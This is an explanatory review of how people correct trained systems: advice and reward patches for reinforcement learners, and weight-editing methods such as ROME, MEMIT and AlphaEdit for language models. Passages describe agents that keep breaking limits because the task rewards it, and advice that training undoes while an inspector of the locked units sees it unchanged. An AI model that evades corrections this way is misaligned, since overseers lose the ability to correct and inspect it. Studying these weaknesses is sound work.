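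Further learning can cancel advice even when training can't change the advice itself. In *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004) kept advice for simulated footballers in a separate unit that training couldn't change. When a rule applied, the unit added 2 to the value of a recommended action or subtracted 2 from that of a discouraged one. The agent chose between actions by adding this number to its own learned estimate of each action's value. If a recommended action turned out badly, the learned estimate could fall by 2 and cancel the advice. The paper describes this as a way for the agent to "unlearn" advice and counts it as an advantage.

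In *Incorporating Advice into Neuroevolution of Adaptive Agents*, Yong, Stanley and colleagues tested what happens when a task changes so that earlier advice no longer works. They evolved a population of 50 networks by mutation and selection, and advised some of them to go around a wall on the right to reach a flag. A confidence setting controlled how often the units holding the advice could mutate, and at a setting of 1 they never mutated. They then moved the flag so that only agents going left could reach it in time.

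Agents with locked advice also learned to go left. They took longer than agents whose advice could mutate, but agents that had never received advice were the slowest, by more than 200 generations. The successful networks still used the units that held the advice, but mutations had turned a route around the right into one around the left. In agents with locked units, those mutations must have been elsewhere in the network. An inspector who checked only the locked units would have found the advice unchanged, even though the agent now did the opposite.

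### Lowering the reward near flagged states

Malomgré and Simoens start from an evaluator, a model that learned from demonstrations how to reward a robot. It contains one to four small networks, called experts. Each expert compresses a description of the robot's state into a short code and then tries to reconstruct the description from that code. The evaluator trains only on demonstrated states, so a good reconstruction suggests that a state resembles the demonstrations. The evaluator gives such a state a reward close to 1. But it may also reconstruct states well that nobody demonstrated. For example, it might give a high reward for an unusual pose, and a robot that should walk could learn to stand still in that pose.

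To find such errors, a search program samples states and looks for ones that have a high reward and also fail a check. In the main experiments, the check is whether any measurement lies outside the range seen in the demonstrations. For each failure, the program places a patch at the code of that state. The combined strength of all the patches at a state s is

S(s) = min(1, Σₑ αₑ(s) Σⱼ ηⱼ exp(−‖zₑ(s) − cⱼ‖² / 2σⱼ²))

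and the new reward is

r(s) = r₀(s) − λS(s), limited to the range from 0 to a fixed maximum

Here r₀ is the original reward, zₑ(s) is expert e's code for the state, and αₑ(s) is the weight the evaluator gives that expert. Patch j has a centre cⱼ, a width σⱼ and a strength ηⱼ, and λ scales the whole reduction. The reward falls most at the flagged state, and less the further the current state's code is from the flagged state's code.

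The table shows a single patch with a width of 0.5 and a strength of 0.8, assuming one expert, λ = 1 and an original reward of 0.9 throughout.

| Distance from the centre | Reduction | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.90 |

The last reduction is exactly zero because the program ignores a patch beyond 3.72 times its width. This cutoff makes a strict regression test possible. Before accepting a patch, the program calculates its effect on every demonstrated state. If any state would lose reward, the program narrows the patch and tries again, and it rejects the patch if the width falls below a minimum. Like the checks against cornerstone cases in ripple-down rules, the test protects only stored examples. It also prevents the program from patching faults too close to a demonstrated state. At the "tight" setting, where the minimum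 width is 0.2, the program can't patch a fault whose code lies within about 0.74 of a demonstrated state's code.

The evaluator's own weights never change, so removing a patch restores the old reward exactly. However, an agent that has already trained on the patched reward would need more training to change its behaviour.

### Returns in five robot tasks

Malomgré and Simoens trained agents for five simulated robots, adding the learned reward to each task's own reward. The table gives average returns over five runs. In the last column, the learned reward used the range check at every step instead of stored patches.

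| Robot | No learned reward | Unpatched | Patched | Check at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 78 | 342 | 341 | 352 |
| Hopper | 3,459 | 3,540 | 3,544 | 3,349 |
| Walker2d | 4,353 | 4,146 | 4,535 | 3,052 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,125 | 10,646 | 11,091 | 9,711 |
| Ant | 2,807 | 3,974 | 4,816 | 2,687 |

Patching has the higher average in four of the five tasks, but the results vary a lot between runs. In Ant, the standard deviation was 1,099 without patches and 594 with them. The patched scores also come from whichever version of the patches did best in each task. In a separate comparison of five levels of strictness, every level scored below the unpatched reward in both HalfCheetah and Ant. The other methods had tuned settings too, so the comparison may still be fair, but someone patching a new system may not get the best version's gains on the first attempt.

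In Swimmer, one version of the patches, with a limit of 1,000 and no tolerance around the demonstrated range, cut the return from 342 to 36, less than half of what the agent achieved with no learned reward. Malomgré and Simoens explain that too many states near the edge of the range lost their reward. Allowing a tolerance of one standard deviation raised the return only to 191. A test on demonstrated states can't rule out such a side effect, because a learning agent also has to pass through states that nobody demonstrated.

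These returns measure whether patches help or harm the robot's main task, but not whether the agent stopped doing something a person objected to. Malomgré and Simoens tested that separately, using explicit rules.

### Rules that the demonstrations don't teach

In one set of experiments, eight simulated four-legged robots walked in both directions through narrow corridors. The researchers wrote four rules: stay clear of walls, stay near the demonstrated route, keep to the right, and keep a distance from other robots. The demonstrations didn't favour either side of the corridor, so the robots couldn't have learned to keep right from them. Every group had these same patches and differed only in the weight given to them, which was zero for the control group.

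Time spent on the right-hand side rose from 50% to 98%, and the patches for keeping a distance cut collisions from 1.90 to 0.27 per robot. Checking the distance rule at every step cut collisions further, to 0.21, but the robots made less progress. At equal collision rates, the robots made more progress with patches than with checks at every step.

| Method | Task throughput at 0.9 collisions per robot | At 0.6 collisions |
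|---|---|---|
| Patches | 3.83 | 3.62 |
| Check at every step, strict penalty | 3.03 | 2.87 |
| Check at every step, gradual penalty | 3.63 | 3.29 |

The rules still needed careful tuning. With a minimum distance of 0.35, the distance rule had almost no effect, because a robot covered about that much ground between decisions and couldn't turn away in time. At 0.5, the same patches prevented two thirds of the collisions. The keep-right rule could also interfere with the task. At a weight that produced 96% compliance, the robots' success rate stayed below 50% in every run.

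Patches had far less effect when breaking the rules increased the agent's reward. In a version of the Ant task, the robot earned 10 points for each checkpoint it passed, and the researchers set limits on its speed, tilt and hip movement. About 78% of the states in the training data broke at least one limit.

| Method | Average return | Steps that break a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | 2.89 | 88.4% |
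| Patches for all three limits | 5.22 | 80.2% |
| Strictest patches for hip movement | 3.30 | 70.4% |
| Check at every step, strict penalty | 0.20 | 1.9% |
| Check at every step, gradual penalty | 1.72 | 1.6% |

The patched robot scored better but still broke a limit in four out of five steps. Under the strict check, it rarely broke a limit, mainly because it barely moved. Most of these runs stopped about halfway through their planned training, and Malomgré and Simoens call the results exploratory.

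### Why the patches had so little effect on Ant

The every-step checks in these experiments lowered the learned reward whenever a rule was broken, without blocking any actions. They too changed the incentive, and the main difference was coverage. In a related analysis of the standard Ant task, Malomgré and Simoens counted 22,810 demonstrated states that broke a limit. The patches lowered the reward by more than 0.1 in only 21.4% of them. The average reward for breaking a limit remained high, falling from 0.63 to 0.54.

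The size of a patch also has a ceiling. The agent's total reward is the task's own reward plus κ times the learned reward, and a patch can't push the learned part below zero. Compare a step that breaks a rule with one that obeys it, and suppose both had the same learned reward r₀ before patching. Even a perfect patch leaves the violation more profitable if

extra task reward from breaking the rule > κ × r₀

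This ignores the steps' effects on later rewards. In Ant, κ starts at 1, and moving faster earns more reward but breaks the speed limit more often. Accordingly, Malomgré and Simoens found that patches reduced violations when the agent trained on the learned reward alone, but not when it also received the task's reward.

The ceiling also drops during training, because κ shrinks slightly with every update. With the listed settings and one update per step, κ would fall to 61% of its starting value in Ant after a million steps, and to less than 1% in HalfCheetah. Designers may want an agent to rely on demonstrations only early in training, but this decay also weakens a safety correction in the same reward term.

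Better coverage delayed the violations but did not prevent them. In the standard Ant task, agents under the strict every-step check broke a limit in 9.5% of steps between 100,000 and 200,000 steps of training. The rate averaged 29% between 400,000 and 600,000 steps and reached 67.7% over the last 100,000, when the robot was getting a high return. The checker still applied the same rule, but the task also kept rewarding violations, and the agent gradually learned to commit them for that reward. The 1.9% from the half-finished runs is therefore less impressive than it first appears.

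### Choosing between advice and a reward patch

When the reward opposes a correction, changing the reward is better in theory than giving advice, because further training on an unchanged reward will remove the advice. The experiments only partly support this. Patches worked well in the corridors but poorly in Ant, where the task rewarded the robot for breaking the limits. So before relying on a patch, an editor should estimate how much the rest of the reward function rewards the fault. In Seaquest, if surfacing takes as long as killing five enemies worth 20 points each, a rescue has to be worth more than 100 points or the submarine will keep fighting.

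Even a large enough patch can miss faulty states that the checker never sampled, and training may lead the agent to them if their rewards are still high. The codes are another possible weakness because each Ant expert compresses 111 measurements into 10 numbers. Two states that differ in a way that matters to a person may have nearly the same code. A patch would then lower the reward for both, or for neither if a demonstrated state is too close. A new reward also does not guarantee that the agent will learn the intended behaviour. Some of the Mario bots trained with altered rewards kept all their faults.

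No study directly compares advice and patches on the same task. Maclin and Shavlik corrected agents that had already trained for up to 2,000 episodes. Malomgré and Simoens built their patches first and then trained agents on the patched reward, so their results don't show how quickly a patch would change an established habit. The change might be slow in their setup, because the agent learns from a store of up to a million past steps, each saved with the reward it earned at the time. If a patch were added halfway through training, the agent would still learn partly from the old rewards until new steps replaced the old ones or somebody recalculated the stored rewards.

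Advice could help during that transition because it can specify the right action before the agent has tried it, whereas a suppression patch only makes certain states less attractive. An editor could therefore use advice to introduce the new behaviour and change the reward to maintain it. This combination would need its own test, in which the task still rewards the old behaviour and training continues long enough to show whether that behaviour slowly returns, as it did in Ant.

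## Writing a new fact into a language model's weights

In knowledge editing, the editor calculates new values for some of a language model's weights and overwrites the old ones, so the change takes effect at once, unlike a reward patch. Many of the methods descend from Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues developed mainly to test a theory about where models store facts (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022).

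### A layer as a store of keys and values

GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". To find out which part of the network supplies the city, Meng and colleagues ran the model three times on each of 1,000 factual sentences. In the first run, they saved all the activations. In the second, they added random noise to the subject's name, which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. In the third, they kept the noise but restored a single saved activation. Restoring the layer 15 activation at the last token of the subject's name raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, and little from attention, which passes information between tokens.

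The feed-forward part of a layer has two weight matrices. The first, together with a nonlinear function, turns the activations at a token into a vector called the key. The second, W, multiplies the key k to give another vector, the value Wk, which the layer adds to the activations for later layers to use. At the last token of "Space Needle", the key identifies the subject, and the value carries properties the model associates with it, such as its city. If this view is right, an editor can change a fact by changing what W returns for one key.

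### The ROME update

Let the columns of K be the keys that a layer already stores and the columns of V their values. Meng and colleagues assume that training has chosen W to minimise the squared error ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The editor wants a new matrix W′ that returns the new value v* for the key k exactly, and otherwise fits the old pairs as closely as possible. Minimising the same error under the condition W′k = v* adds one term, where Λ is a vector of Lagrange multipliers:

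W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for KKᵀ, leaves (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ. Since C is symmetric, W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. Putting this into W′k = v* gives Λ, and the complete update is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| W, W′ | The layer's second feed-forward matrix before and after the edit |
| k | The key for the subject, such as the Space Needle |
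| v* | The value that makes the model give the new answer |
| v* − Wk | The gap between the new value and the current one |
| C | KKᵀ, which records how heavily the stored keys use each direction |
| (C⁻¹k)ᵀk | A single number that scales the change so that k maps exactly to v* |

Nobody has a list of the keys from training, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text. To get k, they put 50 short random passages in front of the subject's name and average the resulting keys. They use gradient descent to find a v* that makes the new answer likely, with a penalty for changing how the model completes a phrase like "The Space Needle is a". Once they have v*, the formula gives the change to the weights without further optimisation.

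### A worked edit

Suppose W and C are both the two-by-two identity matrix, so the layer returns every key unchanged. The editor wants the layer to return v* = (0, 1) for the key k = (1, 0). The gap v* − Wk is (−1, 1), C⁻¹k is (1, 0), and the denominator is 1. The edit therefore adds a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and W′ has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The value for any other key q moves by the gap multiplied by (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / (C⁻¹k)ᵀk, which measures how far q overlaps with k.

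| Key | Overlap | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), an unrelated subject | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6), a related subject | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) |

The related key might belong to another Seattle landmark. The editor didn't ask for it to change, but it receives 80% of the edit.

The matrix C can reduce this side effect for some keys but worsen it for others. In the example, C is the identity because the layer has stored (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each. If it had also stored (0.8, 0.6) nine times, the same edit would move that key's value only to (0.61, 0.79), but the unrelated key (0, 1) would return (1.02, −0.02). The formula limits changes along directions that stored keys use often, at the expense of rarer ones. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which usually allows a better compromise, but facts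 about obscure subjects are still the least protected.

### Early results, one fact at a time

To test such edits, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements with paraphrases and questions about related subjects. They used false statements because a model should give them low probability before the edit. The table gives percentages for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of the statements. An answer counts as changed if the new object is more probable than the old one, even if a third answer is more probable than either.

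| Method | New answer preferred | Same, when paraphrased | Related subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

MEND, a method from 2021, trains a second network to convert the gradient for a new fact into a weight change. The results depend on the data used to train this network. When Meng and colleagues trained it on CounterFact, success under paraphrase rose to 97.0%, but the edited model was right about only 5.5% of related subjects.

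### Thousands of facts across several layers

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to large batches with a method called MEMIT. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME enforces the new fact exactly, whereas MEMIT only fits the new facts by least squares alongside the old ones. If K₁ holds the keys of the new facts and R holds their gaps, the change to W is

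Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here C₀ is the estimate of C multiplied by a number, typically 15,000, that sets how strongly the update protects old facts. In the worked example with C₀ equal to the identity, MEMIT would make only half of the requested change. The edited key would return (0.5, 0.5), and the related key would return (0.4, 1).

MEMIT also spreads the change across several layers, which in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, are layers 3 to 8. It first finds the activation at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. It then changes layer 3 to supply a sixth of the difference between the current activation and that target, recomputes the activations, changes layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains, and continues until layer 8 supplies the rest. Each layer should then make about a sixth of the total change, so no single matrix has to change much.

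The next table shows GPT-J after 10,000 edits from zsRE, a set of real questions and answers. MEMIT made the edits all at once, and ROME made them one at a time.

| Method | Edited facts right | Paraphrases right | Unrelated facts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 26.4% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| MEND | 19.4% | 18.6% | 22.4% |
| ROME | 21.0% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 89.7% | 26.6% |

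After 10,000 ROME edits, the model got only about a fifth of the edited facts right and almost no unrelated facts. Plain fine-tuning did much better than ROME or MEND, but this result attracted little attention at the time.

### Keeping edits away from preserved keys

MEMIT trades off preserving old facts against storing new ones, so enough new facts can outweigh the old ones. AlphaEdit (Fang et al., 2025) instead makes no change in the directions used for preserved facts. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) describes the method and repeats its main experiments.

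The editor collects the keys of the facts to preserve in a matrix K₀. From this, AlphaEdit calculates a projection P that removes every component of a vector in the directions those keys use, so PK₀ = 0. Every edit must have the form ΔP. The edited layer then gives

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and returns exactly the same values for the preserved keys, however large Δ is. Within that limit, AlphaEdit fits the new facts, with one penalty for disturbing facts from earlier rounds of editing and another for large changes.

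Suppose the editor in the worked example preserves the key (0.8, 0.6). This leaves only the direction (0.6, −0.8) for the edit to use. If the penalty for large changes is negligible, the edit can still make (1, 0) return (0, 1) without affecting the preserved key. But (0, 1), which the editor didn't preserve, now returns (1.33, −0.33). If the editor preserves that key as well, no direction remains and the edit is impossible. Real layers have far more directions available, but the guarantee covers only the sample of keys in K₀.

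### Storing corrections outside the weights

GRACE (2023) avoids the problem by leaving the weights alone. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a codebook attached to one layer. Each entry contains an activation as its key, a radius around that activation, and a replacement value. When the activation for a new input falls within an entry's radius, GRACE replaces the layer's output with the stored value. Otherwise the layer works as before.

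An entry in the codebook resembles an exception in a ripple-down tree. It applies only under a stated condition, and deleting it should restore the old behaviour exactly. But a pathologist can read a condition such as "sick" or "TSH high", while an editor can't tell from a radius around an activation which questions the entry covers. Models with such an extra module also can't run directly on standard high-speed serving software, as Li, Liu and colleagues point out in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024).

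### Loss of general ability

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied 2,000 facts to GPT-J one by one, without restoring the model in between. With both ROME and MEMIT, answers about related subjects got steadily worse. The models also forgot earlier edits, almost three times as many with ROME as with MEMIT.

Li and colleagues tested how making many edits affects a model's general knowledge, arithmetic and common-sense reasoning, using several models including Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. Most methods did little harm below about 20 edits. With more edits, some caused rapid decline, and only a few preserved general ability through hundreds of edits. The paper is inconsistent about MEND, which its text lists among the methods that caused decline and its figure captions list among those that preserved ability. After 10,000 successive edits with ROME,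 MEMIT or a related method, models replied to every prompt with an empty string or random characters.

This seems to contradict MEMIT's success with 10,000 facts. The main difference is probably that Meng and colleagues solved for all the facts together, whereas Li and colleagues made 10,000 edits one after another, each on top of the last. Corrections to a deployed system usually arrive over months, so the sequential test is closer to an overseer's situation, although an editor could save requests and apply them in batches.

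AlphaEdit was meant to fix this weakness, and the 2026 reproduction by Suresh and Hariharan partly supports that claim. After 2,000 edits in batches of 100, their scores for success, paraphrases and related subjects closely matched the published ones. But Llama3-8B kept its old answer on only 69.0% of related subjects, down from 89.5%. The preserved sample probably didn't cover many of these subjects.

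The researchers then kept editing. The table shows how often each model preferred the new answer.

| Model | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT2-XL | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

A damaged model that ranked the two answers at random would also score about 50%. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the edits had used up the available directions. This suggestion doesn't easily explain why GPT-J recovered after another 5,000 edits, and they leave open whether the recovery was real or a fault in the evaluation. General ability declined more gradually. Llama3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits, while GPT-J's was much more stable.

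The scores also didn't reflect that the models often wrote incoherent text after 2,000 edits. This was partly due to a faulty text-generation routine in the published code, but replacing it fixed only the unedited models' output. A model can thus score 99% on a comparison of two probabilities even when it no longer writes usable sentences.

AlphaEdit succeeded on Qwen2.5-3B but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2. Gemma-2 rescales the output of each feed-forward part before adding it to the activations, which breaks the method's assumption that the effect of a change to W reaches the activations unaltered. The reason for the failure on Phi-3 is less certain, because that model ranked the answers almost at random in these tests even before it was edited.

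### Ordinary fine-tuning as an editing method

Researchers had long treated fine-tuning as a weak way to edit facts. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) got results competitive with specialised methods by computing the loss only on the words of the new answer and making other small changes. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (ICLR 2026), Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) attributed fine-tuning's bad reputation to a simpler cause, which was that earlier studies had trained on one fact until the model learned it, then moved to the next and never returned.

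Yang and colleagues instead trained on the whole list repeatedly, as people normally do. With 1,000 zsRE facts and Llama-3-8B, this change alone raised the success rate of one fine-tuning method from 75.3% to 99.7%, and of another from 3.8% to 90.5%. By the end of training under the old procedure, the model retained 96% of the last fifth of the facts but only 51% of the first fifth. Training on several facts per step also preserved more of the model's general ability.

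They then fine-tuned 160 places in Llama-3-8B separately, and nearly all of them could learn the new facts. This weakens the case for ROME's account of storage, because if an edit works almost anywhere, its success in a middle layer is poor evidence that the fact was stored there. The places differed more in their side effects, and changing only the second feed-forward matrix in a later layer usually did little damage.

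The resulting method, LocFT-BF, changes one such place. The table compares it with two other methods after 3,000 zsRE edits. Each cell gives, in order, the percentage of edits that worked, the percentage that worked when rephrased, and the average score on five general benchmarks.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – / – / 57.3 | – / – / 44.8 | – / – / 58.5 |
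| MEMIT | 26.2 / 23.3 / 25.7 | 24.3 / 19.6 / 18.1 | 39.6 / 32.1 / 47.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 / 40.6 / 54.7 | 3.3 / 3.0 / 15.1 | 2.7 / 2.3 / 16.3 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 / 75.8 / 57.0 | 98.9 / 49.6 / 42.7 | 98.9 / 74.4 / 59.1 |

AlphaEdit did much worse on Qwen in Yang and colleagues' test than in the reproduction, which used a smaller model from the same family. Yang and colleagues used a stricter test, requiring the model to generate the right answer instead of comparing two probabilities. That can't fully explain the difference, because the model's general benchmark score collapsed too.

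LocFT-BF also handled 100,000 edits to Qwen2.5-72B. It got 99.8% of them right, and the general score fell only from 64.8 to 62.5. But success on rephrased questions was 57.6%. On CounterFact, where irrelevant text comes before the question, it was just 11.8% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Yang and colleagues also didn't report whether related subjects kept their old answers, a test on which fine-tuning did badly in 2022. The general score can't replace that test, because a model can keep its arithmetic and general knowledge and still wrongly place several other landmarks in Paris after an edit to one.

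The method is a hand edit only in a loose sense, since a person writes the answers but ordinary training finds the weights. To add a fact later without losing the earlier ones, the editor should keep the full list of facts and train on all of it again. Yang and colleagues consider the training time acceptable, at under a second per edit in their main comparison.

### Facts that follow from an edit

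A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris doesn't reliably conclude that Seattle has lost its best-known landmark. ROME changes the value for one subject's key, and a question that starts from Seattle produces a different key. Meng and colleagues found that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. Li and colleagues, summarising other research, report that models often struggle to use edited facts in reasoning.

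An edit can also lead a model to make related claims that the editor never specified. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had worked with the surgeon Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. Meng and colleagues warn that edited models produce plausible new claims without evidence. A test that checks only the edited sentence and its paraphrases would miss these invented claims, as well as any conclusions the model should draw from the edit but doesn't.

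### Editing how a model writes code

Programming tests behaviour more directly, because a model has to use what it has learned. When a software library changes a function, a model trained on older code keeps writing the old call. In *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025) invented 140 such changes so that no model could have seen them in training. In one, `tuple` becomes `create_tuple`, and in another, `max` returns a position as well as a value. Their 2,040 test items include problems with and without a changed function. They ran the models' programs in a version of Python with the new functions.

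The table gives results for CodeLlama, one of three models with about 7 billion parameters. Each number is the share of problems where at least one of five attempts passed every test. FT-L is a restricted form of fine-tuning.

| Method | One edit: changed function | One edit: other problems | Many edits: changed functions | Many edits: other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
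| FT-L | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| ROME | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MEMIT | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A single ROME or MEMIT edit made CodeLlama fail more than half of the problems unrelated to the edit. After many edits, it solved none of them. Other combinations of method and model failed just as completely, and one produced only the Python keyword `def`, over and over.

Many of the passing programs avoided the changed function, so the better scores overstate how well the edits worked. On problems that the unedited model had solved with the original function, CodeLlama with GRACE passed 41%. It used the new version correctly on 13% and avoided the function on the other 28%. Chhetri and colleagues therefore wrote problems that required the function. No model passed more than 20% of these after editing with any method, compared with 40% to 80% before. The scores are all multiples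 of 10%, so this set was probably very small.

Much of GRACE's lead may even come from how little it changed. Lin and colleagues used real outdated calls, such as PyTorch's `torch.svd`, to test whether an edit carried over to new code. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Coder, a 3-billion-parameter model, produced the right call. The last column shows how often it kept its previous call in unrelated code.

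| Method | Edited prompt | Same code, reworded | Different code | Unrelated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.7% | 5.1% | 2.6% | 99.3% |
| ROME | 2.0% | 2.9% | 4.4% | 43.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 7.1% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 85.2% |
| GRACE | 97.8% | 6.3% | 2.8% | 99.2% |
| AdaLoRA | 98.1% | 89.5% | 71.4% | 49.2% |
| AdaLoRA-L | 98.2% | 90.8% | 74.3% | 88.1% |
| ReplaceAPI | 97.8% | 84.4% | 97.2% | 99.2% |

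GRACE corrected the output for the exact prompt almost every time, but even renaming the variables could put the input outside the radius within which the edit applies. AdaLoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains small additional matrices, also applied the correction to different code but changed half of the unrelated calls. Lin and colleagues reduced this damage with AdaLoRA-L, which does not edit the layers that matter for every function.

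ReplaceAPI is a rule that checks the finished code against a list of outdated calls, swaps in the new name and lets the model continue from there, without editing the model itself. It did best overall at choosing the right function without disturbing anything else, but it often left the wrong arguments. On the edited prompts it reproduced the whole correct line in only 22.8% of cases, compared with 63.9% for AdaLoRA-L. The user also sees nothing until the output is complete.

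### From facts to conduct

An overseer usually wants to change what a model does, for instance to stop it flattering users or revealing private data. Tests on facts provide little evidence about whether ROME and its successors can do this. Meng and colleagues didn't even investigate logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. Methods that calculate weight changes from keys and values mostly failed on code, where the right action depends on context. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a clear subject. A fact about the Space Needle has an obvious key, but many different pieces of code can lead up to the same function call.

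This difficulty is greater for rules of conduct. "Don't reveal private data" should apply to requests with very different keys, including ones nobody has thought of. ROME changes the model's responses to other inputs only as far as their keys overlap with the edited one. An edit with little overlap would miss most of these requests, and one with enough overlap to cover them would also change many harmless answers.

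*CounterMoral* (2026) comes closer to editing behaviour by applying fact-editing methods to moral judgements, mostly in GPT2-XL, a model from 2019. For ROME, it makes the edit at the last word of the phrase describing an action. But a judgement about a named action is much like a fact about a named building, and a model could learn to call an action wrong while still helping people to do it.

There is better evidence that fact edits can damage a model's behaviour by accident. Li and colleagues found that a few dozen edits could lower scores on tests of truthfulness and of recognising toxic language. Suresh and Hariharan tested Llama3-8B on XSTest, which mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that only sound dangerous. The model's score stayed stable until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply. An overseer who uses these methods to update facts should therefore test refusals as well,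 even if none of the edits concerns safety.

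## What fine-tuning does to edited facts

A company that corrects facts in a language model may later fine-tune the model for another purpose, such as answering customers. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how well such corrections survive fine-tuning in *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (another version of *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*). The version for the KDD 2026 conference covers 254 combinations of model, editing method, dataset, number of edits and kind of fine-tuning. It includes three editing methods, but the results below are only for MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Wen and Zhang ran a smaller experiment that also followed facts from the model's original training. Both studies found that fine-tuning can remove edits, but they seem to disagree about whether it helps to leave the edited layers untrained.

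### Three ways to fine-tune

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains two small matrices, A and B, whose product it adds to W:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. DoRA is a variant that splits each weight matrix into a magnitude and a direction and adapts both.

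LoRA leaves the edited numbers in W unchanged, but the edit can still stop working because the model now computes with W + BA. Removing BA would restore the edit, whereas after full fine-tuning the company would need a saved copy of the edited model to restore it.

### Success before and after

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned edited models on 170,000 commonsense questions, most of them multiple-choice. The table gives success scores, in percent, for 10,000 edits from zsRE, the set of real questions and answers.

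| Model and editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 96.6 | 66.5 | 67.8 | 89.4 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 89.8 | 50.0 | 23.6 | 74.6 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 62.6 | 20.3 | 20.7 | 63.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 62.3 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 22.1 |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 48.6 | 48.6 | 48.2 | 14.0 |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 84.3 | 46.0 | 45.4 | 24.4 |

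Smaller sets of edits didn't always survive fine-tuning better. Llama 2's score with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits fell from 93.23% to 50.45% after LoRA, while GPT-J's score with 10,000 MEMIT edits fell only from 96.63% to 89.38% after full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is therefore not a reliable way to remove a malicious edit either.

Full fine-tuning did the least damage to edits in GPT-J and the most in Llama 2. In GPT-2 XL, it left MEMIT's edits in place but removed AlphaEdit's. Cheng and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit's edits are generally easier to remove, though with LoRA on GPT-2 XL, MEMIT lost slightly more. They suggest that edits last longer in larger models, but Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) lost about 40% of its score on average, almost the same as GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion), while GPT-J (6 billion) lost 16%. They also suggest that GPT-J is more robust because its edited matrices are larger,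 but by their figures these differ in size from Llama 2's by only 14%, which seems too little to explain the gap.

Some of Llama 2's losses may reflect damage to the whole model. On CounterFact, the collection of false statements, an edit succeeds if the model ranks the new answer above the old one. After full fine-tuning, Llama 2 scored between 47% and 49% in five of six settings, close to the 50% expected from random ranking. The sixth result looks like a copying error, because all four of its figures also appear in the zsRE results. Editing Llama 2 first also made fine-tuning less effective, lowering its scores on the commonsense questions by an average of 37% with full fine-tuning and 11% with LoRA.

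The content of the fine-tuning data matters too. Cheng and colleagues repeated six of their tests with HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts to answer. In five of them, edits did 2 to 14 percentage points worse after training on HotpotQA than after training on commonsense questions. This could be because training on facts interferes more with other facts, but they didn't test that directly.

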